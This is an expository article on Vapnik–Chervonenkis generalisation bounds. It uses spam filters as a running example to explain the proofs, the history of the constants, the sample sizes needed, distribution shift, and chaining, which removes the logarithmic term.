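# VC-dimension generalisation bounds and their use under distribution shift

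## Learning from a sample, and what changes when the data change

A Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) generalisation bound is an upper limit on how much worse a learned rule can do on new data than on the data used to choose it. It is a result in statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a computer can learn a rule from examples, and is named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, two Soviet mathematicians who announced the underlying theorem in 1968. The limit depends on the number of examples, the richness of the set of rules from which the learning method chose, and the chance of failure that the user will accept. The theorem also requires the old and new data to follow the same probability distribution. In practice they often do not, so researchers have tried to extend the bound to data that differ from the training data.

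### True error and empirical error

A spam filter takes an e-mail as input and labels it spam or legitimate. A rule that assigns one of two labels to every possible input is a classifier, and the search for a good one is binary classification. Suppose that the users of a mail service have labelled m of their past e-mails by hand. These labelled e-mails are the sample. They are drawn from a distribution D, which determines how likely each kind of e-mail is to arrive, and with which label.

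The *true error* of a filter is the probability that it mislabels a fresh e-mail from D. Its *empirical error* is the fraction of the m sample e-mails that it mislabels. We can compute the empirical error from the sample, but not the true error, because we don't know D. Generalisation bounds are about the gap between the two.

The learning method chooses from a limited set of filters, the *hypothesis class* H, which its designer settles before looking at the data. In one simple class, each filter has a watch list drawn from a vocabulary of 100 suspicious words and flags any e-mail that contains at least one word on its list. The list can be any subset of the vocabulary, so the class contains 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, filters. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) picks the filter in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample.

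Without a restriction on the hypothesis class, a learner can fit the sample perfectly and still predict badly on new data. *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, gives the example of a spam filter that memorises every e-mail the user has marked as spam and lets everything else through. Its empirical error is zero, but it misses most new spam because spammers seldom send the same text twice. Its true error is therefore roughly the share of spam in the mailbox.

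### One filter and many filters

For a single filter that somebody fixed before seeing the sample, the gap is easy to control. Each sample e-mail counts 1 if the filter gets it wrong and 0 otherwise, so the sample amounts to m independent tosses of a coin whose bias is the true error. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent bounded quantities, then gives

P( |empirical error − true error| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²).

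Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the allowed probability of failure, and solving for ε shows that the gap is at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 e-mails and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.0136. If a filter mislabels 3% of the sample, its true error is therefore between about 1.6% and 4.4%, with at least 95% confidence.

It is essential that the filter was fixed in advance. Suppose 1,000 worthless filters each label e-mails by tossing a coin, so that every one has a true error of one half. On a sample of ten e-mails, any given filter gets all ten right with probability 1 in 1,024, but the probability that at least one of the thousand does so is about 62%. ERM selects such a filter if there is one, and its empirical error is zero. Hoeffding's inequality is still correct, but it does not apply to the selected filter, because the choice depended on the sample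 and the filter's ten results are not ten fresh tosses.

The *union bound* repairs the argument for a finite class. It is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. Let each event be "this particular filter has a gap above ε", and add up over all the filters in H. The probability that any of them has a gap above ε is at most 2|H|·exp(−2mε²), where |H| is the number of filters. Solving for ε as before gives a gap of at most

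√( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2m) )

for every filter in the class at once. It therefore holds for the filter that ERM picks, whichever that turns out to be. ERM also cannot do much worse than the best filter in H. The chosen filter's true error is at most its empirical error plus ε. Its empirical error is no higher than that of the best filter, which in turn is at most the best filter's true error plus ε. So ERM loses at most 2ε.

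For the 100-word vocabulary, with 10,000 e-mails and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 6.0 percentage points. Going from one filter to 10³⁰ makes this bound only about four and a half times larger, because it depends on the logarithm of the size of the class. The bound rises to 18.7 points for a vocabulary of 1,000 words and to 59 points for one of 10,000 words. At 59 points it is *vacuous*, because it allows a true error worse than guessing even for a filter with no mistakes on the sample.

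In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) started from the observation that Bernoulli's theorem, the oldest law of large numbers, covers the frequency of one event, while many applications require judgements about a whole class of events from the same sample. A class has *uniform convergence* when empirical error is close to true error for every classifier in it. Most users don't need a property this strong. To estimate the error of a finished filter, they can keep 10,000 labelled e-mails out of training and apply Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed classifier, which gives a gap of 1.4 points between empirical and true error and doesn't depend on H. The uniform bound is useful because it explains why choosing the classifier with the lowest empirical error works.

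### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Suppose existing software gives each e-mail a real-valued spam score, and a filter flags every e-mail that scores above a threshold. There is one filter for every real number, so |H| is infinite. The sum in the union bound is then also infinite, and the bound gives no guarantee.

One way around this is to count only the thresholds a computer can store. With 64 bits there are at most 2⁶⁴ of them, and 10,000 e-mails give a bound on the gap of 4.9 points. With 32 bits the bound is 3.6 points. Krishnamurthy (2017), in the lecture notes *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, finds this trick unsatisfying because the result depends on the implementation. The objection seems right, since the number format changes the bound but has almost no effect on which e-mails the filter flags.

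A better measure of a class is the number of different labellings it can produce on a finite set of points, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis captured in their growth function. However many thresholds there are, they can divide m e-mails with different scores in only m + 1 ways, since all the thresholds between two neighbouring scores have the same effect. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's example at the other extreme is the class of all open subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, which can produce all 2ʳ labellings of any r points in the interval.

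A class *shatters* a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. The *VC dimension*, d, of the class is the size of the largest set that it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest set. Proving that a class has VC dimension d requires finding one set of d points that it shatters and showing that it shatters no set of d + 1 points.

- Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1. A threshold can go on either side of a single point, so both labels are possible. With two points, no threshold flags the lower one and passes the higher one.
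- Intervals, where the filter flags scores between a lower and an upper limit, have VC dimension 2. An interval can contain both of two points, either one, or neither. With three points, no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one.
- Linear classifiers in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1. Such a filter might count n different words, multiply each count by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a cut-off. It can label the origin and the n points at distance 1 along the axes in any way at all. For n + 2 points, a theorem of Radon guarantees a division into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and no flat boundary separates those two groups.

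In these cases d equals the number of adjustable parameters, but that is not true in general. The class of filters that flag x whenever sin(θx) is positive has one parameter, θ, and infinite VC dimension. The size of a finite class H limits d but doesn't determine it. Shattering d points takes at least 2ᵈ members, so d is at most log₂|H|, as Krishnamurthy notes. The watch lists reach that limit, with d = 100, because 100 e-mails that each contain one different word from the vocabulary form a shattered set. Thresholds restricted to a million fixed positions have d = 1, far below their limit of about 20.

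An infinite VC dimension rules out any general guarantee. For every m, H then shatters some set of 2m points, and we can let D spread its probability evenly over them. A sample of m examples leaves at least half of the points unseen, and the labels in the sample don't constrain the others, because H contains a classifier for every combination of labels. Krishnamurthy gives the standard quantitative result that, for any learning method, there is a distribution on which some classifier in H makes no mistakes but the method has a true error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The VC theorem shows that a finite VC dimension is enough for uniform convergence.

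### Probably approximately correct learning

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) gave learnability its now usual form. Valiant asked for an algorithm that, for every concept in a class and every distribution of examples, returns a rule with small error with high probability. A single parameter, h, set both limits. The algorithm could fail with probability at most 1/h, and its rule could miss at most a fraction 1/h of the positive examples. The algorithm also had to run in polynomial time. Later authors split h into ε for the error and δ for the probability of failure, and in statistical work they usually drop the condition on running time. The result is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

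The definition has two versions. In the *realizable* case, some classifier in H makes no mistakes, so the learner can aim for a true error close to zero. The *agnostic* case drops this assumption, so the learner can only aim for an error close to that of the best classifier in H, even if that error is high.

The realizable case needs much less data. A filter with a true error above ε makes no mistakes on m e-mails with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ exp(−εm). Summing over the class shows that, with probability 1 − δ, every filter that makes no mistakes on the sample has a true error of at most ln(|H|/δ)/m. For the 100-word watch lists and 10,000 e-mails, this bound is 0.7%, compared with a gap of 6.0 percentage points in the agnostic case. Real spam filtering is agnostic, since two users can label the same e-mail differently.

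All of these results hold for any distribution D, as long as the sample and the fresh e-mail come from the same D and the draws are independent.

### Moving the filter to a new user

*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) uses the example of a spam filter that a provider trains on its existing users' mail and then wants to adapt for a new user. The existing users' mail is the *source*, which supplies the training data, and the new user's mail is the *target*. The paper uses a single labelling rule for both. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) drops this restriction and gives the source and target each their own input distribution and labelling rule. Its first theorem therefore adds two terms to the source error, one for the gap between the input distributions and one for the gap between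 the labelling rules.

The two gaps are different problems. Under *covariate shift*, the new user agrees with existing users on what is spam but receives a different mix of e-mails. Suppose the filter misclassifies 1% of personal messages and 20% of newsletters. If newsletters make up 5% of existing users' mail, the source error is about 2%. If they make up 60% of the new user's mail, the target error is 12.4%, even though the filter and the users' judgements of what is spam are the same.

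The labelling rule can change even when the mail stays exactly the same. Suppose existing users report a certain newsletter as spam, but a new user has subscribed to it. If the newsletter makes up 5% of the mail and the filter correctly blocks it for everyone else, the new user's error rate is 5 percentage points higher than theirs. Comparing unlabelled mailboxes would not reveal this.

A change of *support* means that the new user receives e-mails that have probability zero at the source, such as e-mails in a language that none of the existing users ever received. The labelling rule may well stay the same, so this can count as an extreme case of covariate shift. It deserves separate treatment because no sample from the existing users, however large, would contain such e-mails.

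The earlier guarantees do not bound the error under the new distribution. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far the empirical error is likely to be from its mean, which is the error under the distribution that supplied the sample. More source data therefore only make the estimate of the source error more precise. A test set held out from the existing users' mail does not help either, because it also measures the source error.

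A small VC dimension does not guarantee a low target error, as the interval filters show. Suppose all source e-mails have scores between 0 and 1, all target e-mails have scores between 1 and 2, and one interval gives the correct labels for both. At the source, e-mails above 0.4 are spam. The true interval could run from 0.4 to 1, in which case all of the new user's mail is legitimate, or from 0.4 to 2, in which case all of it is spam. The source sample is the same in both cases. A filter that flags a share q of the target mail has a target error of q in the first case and 1 − q in the second, so its error is at least 1/2 in one of them. This is true even though the intervals have a VC dimension of only 2 and the labels have no noise, and more source e-mails would not help. If we instead assumed that the class consisted of thresholds and that one threshold was correct for both mailboxes, the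 same sample would be enough for a target error of zero.

Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty in the 2006 paper. With one distribution, a labelling rule that no classifier in H can match can be detected from a large sample, because every classifier in H will have a high empirical error on it. With two distributions, the rule can agree with some classifier in H on the source and disagree substantially with all of them on the target. They nevertheless believed that such cases do not occur in realistic problems if the class is rich enough, because the labelling rule is usually about as simple on one distribution as on the other. This is plausible for the grammatical tagging of words, the task in their experiments. For a new user of a spam filter, it is a guess that labelled mail from the existing users cannot check.

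## The Vapnik–Chervonenkis theorem and its logarithmic term, 1968 to 1998

Vapnik and Chervonenkis extended the union bound to infinite classes by adding up one failure probability for each labelling that the filters can produce on a finite set of e-mails, instead of one for each filter. The logarithm of m in their bound comes from the number of these labellings.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis worked at the Institute of Automation and Remote Control in Moscow, where learning machines were a popular subject in the 1960s. They had their results in draft by July 1966 and announced them in a three-page note in the proceedings of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, *The uniform convergence of frequencies of the appearance of events to their probabilities* (1968). Bottou observes in *In hindsight* (2013) that the page limit forced them to keep only what they thought essential. They kept the remark that a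 uniform law of large numbers "is necessary in the construction of learning algorithms". They had no room to prove the combinatorial result on which everything else depends, and they only sketched the other proofs. The full proofs appeared in the 1971 paper.

### The theorem and its proof

Write G(n) for the *growth function* of H, the largest number of different labellings that H can give to n e-mails. In the 1971 paper Vapnik and Chervonenkis prove that, when m is at least 2/ε²,

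P( some classifier in H has |empirical error − true error| > ε ) ≤ 4·G(2m)·exp(−mε²/8).

G(2m) takes the place of |H| in the finite-class bound. It counts labellings of 2m e-mails, although the sample has only m, because counting labellings of the sample is not enough for the union bound. Two filters that label the whole sample alike have the same empirical error, but they can disagree on the rest of the mail and so have different true errors. The proof therefore has to remove the true error before counting labellings.

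It does so with a second sample of m labelled e-mails, drawn independently from the same distribution D. Nobody collects this sample, which textbooks call the *ghost sample*; it exists only in the argument. Suppose that on the real sample some filter h has a gap of more than ε. We found h by looking at the real sample, but the ghost sample is independent of that choice, so there h behaves like a filter fixed in advance. Its error on the ghost sample has the true error as its mean and a variance of at most 1/(4m). By Chebyshev's inequality, it lies within ε/2 of the true error with probability at least 1 − 1/(mε²), which is at least one half when m ≥ 2/ε². When that happens, the errors of h on the two samples differ by more than ε/2. Hence

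P( some gap exceeds ε ) ≤ 2·P( some filter's errors on the two samples differ by more than ε/2 ).

The condition on m costs nothing, because for smaller m the right-hand side of the theorem is above 1 anyway.

Now only 2m e-mails matter. They all come independently from D, so every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. We can therefore draw all 2m first and then split them at random into a training half and a ghost half, and swapping e-mails between the halves does not change any probability. This step requires the training and ghost e-mails to share one distribution. If the ghost sample came from a new user's mailbox, a newsletter would be more likely in one half than in the other, and swapping e-mails would change the probabilities.

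Once the pool is fixed, a filter's errors on it depend only on how the filter labels the 2m e-mails, so even an infinite class of filters produces at most G(2m) patterns of errors. The union bound over these patterns contributes the factor G(2m).

The remaining step is to bound the probability that, for a single pattern of K errors among 2m e-mails, a random split into halves gives error rates that differ by more than ε/2. When they do, each half's rate is more than ε/4 away from the rate in the whole pool. Vapnik and Chervonenkis left out their estimate of this probability, calling it "a simple but long computation". The lecture notes *A second look at the theory of generalization* give a shorter proof. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for draws without replacement from a finite pool, so the probability is at most 2·exp(−2m(ε/4)²) = 2·exp(−mε²/8). Multiplying by G(2m), and by the 2 from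 the ghost sample, gives the theorem.

### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

The theorem is useful only if G(2m) grows more slowly than the exponential term shrinks. For a class that can label any number of points in every way, G(2m) is 2²ᵐ and the bound is useless. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that either G(n) = 2ⁿ for every n or G(n) is at most a polynomial in n, so a growth function such as 2^√n can't occur.

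The lemma that now carries the names of Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah gives the sharp version. If H has VC dimension d, then

G(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d),

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The proof is an induction on the number of points, and the idea is already in the 1971 paper. Take n points, set the last one aside, and look at the labellings of the other n − 1. Let a be the number that extend to the last point in only one way, and b the number that extend in both ways, with the last point flagged and with it passed. The n points then have a + 2b labellings, which we can write as (a + b) + b.

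The a + b labellings come from a class of dimension at most d on n − 1 points. The b labellings have dimension at most d − 1, because if they shattered d points, adding the last point, which can take either label in each case, would give d + 1 points shattered by H, and H shatters no set that large. So the count for (n, d) is at most the count for (n − 1, d) plus the count for (n − 1, d − 1). The sums above satisfy this recurrence with equality, by the rule of Pascal's triangle.

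For n ≥ d a short calculation turns the sum into something easier to use. Since d/n is at most 1, multiplying the i-th term by (n/d)ᵈ⁻ⁱ can only increase it. The sum is therefore at most (n/d)ᵈ times the sum of C(n,i)·(d/n)ⁱ, and by the binomial theorem that second sum is at most (1 + d/n)ⁿ, which is below eᵈ. So

G(n) ≤ (en/d)ᵈ for n ≥ d.

The 1971 paper has a weaker estimate, G(n) ≤ nᵈ⁺¹ + 1. Vapnik and Chervonenkis were still working with the first n at which G(n) is less than 2ⁿ, which is d + 1, instead of the VC dimension d, and their binomial sum has one term too many. For thresholds on a spam score, where d = 1, their estimate is n² + 1, while the sum in the lemma gives the exact value, n + 1.

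Bottou reports that Sauer's 1972 bound is the best possible. He also tried to find out how several people came to the same lemma within a few years. Sauer told him that Paul Erdős had brought the question on a visit to Calgary, but could not remember the context. Sauer had also heard that Shelah asked Micha Perles for a proof, that both forgot about it, and that Shelah then asked Perles again. Bottou suspects that the 1968 note and a favourable review of it by the mathematician Richard Dudley started the question circulating, but says this cannot be established with certainty.

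### The bound in terms of the VC dimension

Put the lemma into the theorem with n = 2m, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H satisfies

true error ≤ empirical error + √( (8/m)·( d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ) ) ).

We can trace each constant to a step of the proof.

- The 2 inside the logarithm is there because the ghost sample doubles the number of points to label.
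- The e and the d in the denominator both come from the simplified form of the Sauer–Shelah lemma.
- The 4 is a product of two factors of 2. The ghost sample contributes one, because it reveals a bad filter only half the time, and Hoeffding's inequality contributes the other, because the gap can go in either direction.
- The 8 comes from halving ε twice, once to pass to the ghost sample and once to pass from the gap between the halves to the distance from the pool. Hoeffding's exponent 2mε² then shrinks by a factor of 16.

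A linear filter that counts nine words has d = 10. If it learns from 10,000 e-mails with δ = 0.05, then d ln(2em/d) is 86.0, ln(4/δ) is 4.4, and the bound on the gap is 0.27. The filter can label the pool of 20,000 e-mails in at most about 10³⁷ ways, out of roughly 10⁶⁰²⁰ possible ways. Even so, if it makes no mistakes on the sample, the bound guarantees only that its true error is at most 27%.

The capacity term appears in print in several forms. The expression d(ln(2m/d) + 1) equals d ln(2em/d), since ln e = 1. The cruder d ln(2m) comes from the estimate G(n) ≤ nᵈ + 1 after dropping the negligible 1, and gives 0.288 in the example instead of 0.269. It is the better choice for very simple classes, since with d = 1 it is almost exact, while the form with e is too large by 1.

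Authors also write d ln(2m/d), without the + 1. This doesn't change the order of magnitude, because for m ≥ d adding the 1 multiplies the term by at most about 2.4. But the shortened formula doesn't follow from the lemma. C(n,d) alone is at least (n/d)ᵈ, so a class that reaches the Sauer–Shelah limit always has more than (2m/d)ᵈ labellings of 2m points. In the example the shortened formula gives 0.254, about 6% too low. It is still a true bound when the constant in front is 8, but only because later proofs improved that constant by more than enough to make up for the missing 1. When the constant is 1, the + 1 is needed.

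### From 8 to 4 to 1

*The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999; first edition 1995) gives the history of the leading constant under the heading "Racing for the constant". Vapnik writes the exponential in the theorem as exp(−amε²), so 1/a is the constant under the root. In 1968 and 1971 a was 1/8, and Vapnik improved it to 1/4 in 1979. Bottou showed him a proof with a = 1 in 1991, and Parrondo and Van den Broeck also obtained this value and published it in 1993.

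The lecture-note argument is loose because it treats each half of the randomly split pool as a set of independent draws. The pool contains a fixed number of errors, so those that don't fall in one half must fall in the other, and this makes the variance of each half's error rate about half what independent draws would give. The sharper estimate for the probability that the halves differ by t is about 2·exp(−mt²). Setting t = ε/2 then replaces the 8 in the exponent with a 4.

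The step to 1 comes from not halving ε at the ghost sample. One doesn't need the ghost error to be close to the true error. For an upper bound on the true error it is enough that the ghost error is no smaller, and a binomial variable reaches or exceeds its mean with probability above 1/4 except when the mean is very small. The halves then differ by the whole of ε. Excluding the exceptional case costs a small extra term. Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021), in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*, give the bound of Vapnik's 1998 textbook as

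true error ≤ empirical error + 1/m + √( (1/m)·( ln G(2m) + ln(4/δ) ) ).

The version in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* has the same square-root term but omits the 1/m term, which is 0.0001 in the example. The table compares the versions for d = 10, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Form of the bound | Expression under the root, times m | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 theorem with its own estimate of G | 8·((d + 1) ln(2m) + ln(4/δ)) | 0.301 |
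| 1971 theorem with the Sauer–Shelah lemma | 8·(d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ)) | 0.269 |
| Constant of 1979 | 4·(d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ)) | 0.190 |
| Constant of 1991 | d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ) | 0.095 |

Many textbooks have kept the 8 because its proof is the simplest. *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*, a textbook chapter, gives it alongside a bound derived another way. To derive the second bound, the chapter first measures how well the class can fit random labels on the sample, then bounds that quantity using the growth function. The result is √(2 ln G(m)/m) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), with G evaluated at m instead of 2m, which gives 0.138 in the example. The chapter correctly notes that the two bounds differ only by constants, but in the example those constants make the difference between a bound of 27 points and one of 14.

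The natural limit for the constant a in the exponent is 2, its value in Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed filter. Vapnik compares his bound with a result that Smirnov proved in 1933 for thresholds on a line. For large m, the probability that the true share of e-mails below some threshold exceeds the sample share by more than ε is exp(−2mε²). With 10,000 e-mails and δ = 0.05, this gives a gap of 1.2 percentage points for all thresholds at once. The bound with a = 1 gives 3.8 points, using the exact count of 2m + 1 labellings, and the 1971 bound gives 10.7. Devroye reached a = 2 for general classes in 1988, but with a larger capacity term, and Vapnik considers the bound with a = 1 better for the cases that matter in practice.

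### How many examples are enough

A user who wants a gap of at most ε has to solve the bound for m, which appears on both sides:

m ≥ (8/ε²)·( d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ) ).

We can insert a guess for m on the right, compute a new m, and repeat. The values settle after a few rounds. To get a closed formula, we can use the inequality ln x ≤ αx − ln α − 1, which holds for all positive x and α. With x = m/d and α = ε²/16, the part that contains m becomes m/2 and moves to the left, which leaves

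m ≥ (16/ε²)·( d ln(32/ε²) + ln(4/δ) ).

This is sufficient but overestimates the sample size needed. For d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 it gives about 136,000 e-mails, but repeated substitution shows that 89,900 are enough. The next table uses substitution throughout and omits the 1/m term of the constant-1 bound.

| d | δ | ε | m with constant 8 | m with constant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 89,900 | 8,900 |
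| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 99,300 | 10,100 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 175,900 | 17,400 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 407,900 | 41,900 |

Making the allowed failure probability δ 50,000 times smaller raises the required sample by about a tenth, because δ enters only through ln(4/δ), which is added to a term equal to d times a logarithm. Doubling the VC dimension d, by contrast, nearly doubles the sample. Halving ε multiplies it by about four and a half, with a factor of four from 1/ε² and the rest from the logarithm.

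Vapnik calls a sample small when m/d is below about 20. At 20, the constant-1 bound allows a gap of 48 percentage points even without the δ term, so for samples he calls small, the bound is vacuous or close to it.

The bound grows only slowly as δ shrinks, which matters for *structural risk minimisation*, a method that Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed in 1974. The designer arranges a series of nested classes, for example filters that may count one word, then two, then three. Moving to a larger class never raises the smallest empirical error, but it does raise the root term. The method picks the class, and the filter in it, for which the sum of the two is smallest. To keep the total failure probability within δ when choosing among 100 classes, the designer gives each class a failure probability of δ/100, which in the example changes the constant-8 bound only from 0.269 to 0.276. How well the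 bound guides the choice of complexity depends on whether it is about equally loose for all the classes, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

### Smaller gaps when the errors are few

The root term is the same for a filter that makes no mistakes and for one that is wrong half of the time, but the sampling error of the two filters differs. If a fixed filter has true error R, its error rate on m e-mails has variance R(1 − R)/m, so the standard deviation at R = 0.01 is about a fifth of what it is at R = 0.5.

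The *relative-deviation* bound makes use of this by limiting the gap divided by √R. Let E stand for (ln G(2m) + ln(4/δ))/m, the quantity under the root in the constant-1 bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H has a true error R and an empirical error r with R − r ≤ 2√(E·R). This is a quadratic inequality in √R, and solving it gives

R ≤ r + 2E·( 1 + √(1 + r/E) ).

Leboeuf and colleagues use this form for Vapnik's version. When r is 0, the bound on the gap is 4E, which shrinks like 1/m. When r is much larger than E, the bound is close to 2√(E·r), which shrinks like 1/√m. In the example, E is 0.0090, so the bound is 3.6 points for a filter with no mistakes on the sample, 5.6 points at an empirical error of 3%, and 8.1 points at 10%. Above an empirical error of roughly 15.5%, the ordinary constant-1 bound, at 9.5 points, is smaller.

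For small samples, the relative bound can be looser than the ordinary one. At r = 0 it is tighter only if 4E is below √E, that is, if the ordinary bound is already under a quarter. Leboeuf and colleagues compare the bounds for d = 50 and m = 2,000, where E is 0.137. For a filter with no mistakes, the ordinary bound is 0.370 and the relative bound is 0.547, which is higher than the error rate of random guessing.

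For the realizable case, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved in *Learnability and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989) that any classifier with no mistakes on the sample has a true error of order (d ln(m/d) + ln(1/δ))/m. The argument is a variant of the 1971 proof, and simpler. Suppose some filter makes no mistakes on the real sample but has a true error above ε. If m is at least 8/ε, then with probability at least one half it makes εm/2 or more mistakes on the ghost sample. Pool the two samples and deal again. All the mistakes, k of them, have to land in the ghost half, and the chance of this is at most 2⁻ᵏ, since each mistake in turn has at most an even chance of going there. The union bound over the labellings then gives a failure probability of at most

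2·G(2m)·2^(−εm/2).

The exponent contains ε where the general theorem has ε², so the error bound falls like 1/m. Solving for ε in the example gives 2.6%. Bounding the true error at 10% requires about 2,100 e-mails, compared with 8,900 under the constant-1 bound and 89,900 under the constant-8 bound. These improvements do not apply in the agnostic case.

### Where the slack is

Most practitioners would expect a gap much smaller than 27 points, or even 9.5, for a filter with ten adjustable numbers and 10,000 examples. Bottou (2014), in *Making Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds accurate*, lists the reasons the bound is loose. It must hold for the worst data distribution and for all the classifiers in the class, including those that no sensible learning method would choose. The step to the ghost sample and the use of the VC dimension to estimate the number of labellings are both conservative. The union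 bound also adds the probabilities of events as if they hardly overlapped.

For the watch lists of the previous section, with 10,000 e-mails, the plain union bound gave a gap of 6.0 points, while the constant-1 VC bound gives 25. Under the lemma, a class with d = 100 can produce up to about e⁶³⁰ labellings of 20,000 e-mails. Some classes do reach that limit, but the watch lists can never produce more than 2¹⁰⁰, or about e⁶⁹. Using this smaller limit on G lowers the VC bound to 8.6 points, so most of its excess over the union bound comes from describing the class by its dimension alone.

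The looseness that comes from covering every distribution is harder to remove. In the second half of the 1971 paper, Vapnik and Chervonenkis give an exact condition for uniform convergence under a particular distribution D. They define the *entropy* of a class as the average, over random samples of size m, of the base-2 logarithm of the number of labellings that the class gives to the sample. Empirical error converges uniformly to true error if and only if the entropy divided by m tends to zero. A class with infinite VC dimension can meet this condition. If a mailbox only ever received copies of 1,000 different messages, no class could label them in more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, so the entropy could never exceed 1,000. In *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, Vapnik (1999) distinguishes this condition from finite VC dimension, which a user needs when D is unknown. In his book he adds that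 sharper bounds for restricted families of distributions take the same form with a smaller growth function, but that nobody has a general method for computing that function.

Later work recovered part of the loss at the ghost sample, which is imaginary and so need not have m members. Catoni (2004), in *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis Bounds*, let its size vary and obtained better constants. Leboeuf and colleagues did the same and also replaced Hoeffding's inequality with the exact probabilities of the random split, given by the *hypergeometric distribution*. A larger ghost sample gives a steadier estimate of the true error but adds points to label, so there is a best size. Leboeuf and colleagues found that this size is about 4m when the empirical error is below about 10%. Over 880 combinations of settings, choosing the size well improved their bound by 8% to 10%.

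In Leboeuf and colleagues' comparison at d = 50, m = 2,000 and no mistakes on the sample, the new bound is 0.165, against 0.300 for Catoni's and 0.370 for Vapnik's. It is less than half the constant-1 bound and needs no new assumption. They think little more improvement of this kind is possible. The factor of 4 in front of G could at best be reduced to 2, and this would change only a term inside a logarithm. The larger losses come from the union bound and from replacing the typical number of labellings with the largest possible number, and they see no way to avoid these without using information about the distribution. They note that the growth function also introduces the factor ln m, and that the known ways of avoiding it give constants too large for practical use.

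Bottou measured how loose the union bound is in one case. He made 1,000 random splits of 1,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 500 for training and 500 for testing. For each split he trained the same small neural network, LeNet5, which has 60,000 parameters, from the same starting point. He needed no ghost sample because he compared training and test error on a fixed pool of images. The median training error was 7.5% and the median test error 14%. For a class this rich the number of labellings is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the usual argument bounds the median test error by 1.25, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

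He then counted only the error patterns that the network produced. Each of 18,000 splits gave a different pattern, so by a birthday-problem argument there are probably more than 10⁸. The union bound would match the observed test error only if there were 62. The patterns were also similar. Two of them typically differed on about 75 of the 1,000 images, whereas patterns with the same error rates but randomly scattered errors would differ on about 180. So when one pattern has an unusually large gap between training and test error, many similar patterns do too, and the union bound counts nearly the same event many times. Grouping similar patterns and counting the groups instead gave a bound within a factor of two of the observed test error.

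## Whether the logarithm can be removed, 1989 to 2026

For uniform convergence, a sharper way of counting labellings removes the factor ln(2em/d) from the classical bound without changing the learning method. In the realizable case, the factor is necessary for some classifiers that fit the sample perfectly, and removing it requires a different kind of learner.

### Chaining

Bottou's digit experiment indicated how much looser the union bound is because it counts nearly identical error patterns separately. Chaining reduces this looseness by grouping similar patterns at many scales at once. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues explain the method step by step in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026), and credit the result to Richard Dudley's chaining method (1978), Michel Talagrand's bounds for empirical processes (1994) and David Haussler's estimate of the number of groups (1995).

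The argument starts by giving each of the m sample e-mails a random sign, +1 or −1. A filter's score is the sum of the signs of the e-mails it mislabels, divided by m. Each filter's score is zero on average, but the largest score over all the filters in H is usually positive, because some filter happens to make most of its mistakes on e-mails with positive signs. The average of this largest score over the random signs is the *Rademacher complexity* of the class on the sample. By a ghost-sample argument, the expected largest excess of true over empirical error is at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity.

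For a finite list of N error patterns, Massart's lemma limits the Rademacher complexity to R√(2 ln N/m), where R² is the largest fraction of errors in any pattern. Setting R = 1 and N = (em/d)ᵈ gives √(2d ln(em/d)/m), which contains the logarithm. Chaining instead applies the lemma to differences between patterns, for which R can be much smaller.

1. For each level i, choose a list of representatives such that every pattern differs from one of them on at most a share 4⁻ⁱ of the sample. Haussler's lemma says that (C·4ⁱ)ᵈ representatives are enough, where C is a constant and m plays no part.
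2. Approach each pattern through its representatives at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. The step from level i − 1 to level i has length at most 2⁻⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + 2⁻ⁱ = 3·2⁻ⁱ, since the length of a difference is the square root of the share of e-mails it affects. There are at most (C·4ⁱ)²ᵈ different steps.
3. By Massart's lemma, level i contributes at most 3·2⁻ⁱ·√(4d(ln C + i ln 4)/m).

The expression under the square root grows only in proportion to i, while the factor in front halves at every level. The sum over all levels is therefore a constant times √(d/m). The union bound keeps the logarithm because it combines the number of patterns at the finest level with the step length at the coarsest.

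With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every classifier in H is at most a constant times √((d + ln(1/δ))/m). Equivalently, a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough for a gap of ε, whereas the 1971 argument requires (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε². No guarantee in terms of d alone can have a better order. The chained term can also replace the classical one in the transfer bounds that researchers have built on uniform convergence since 2004.

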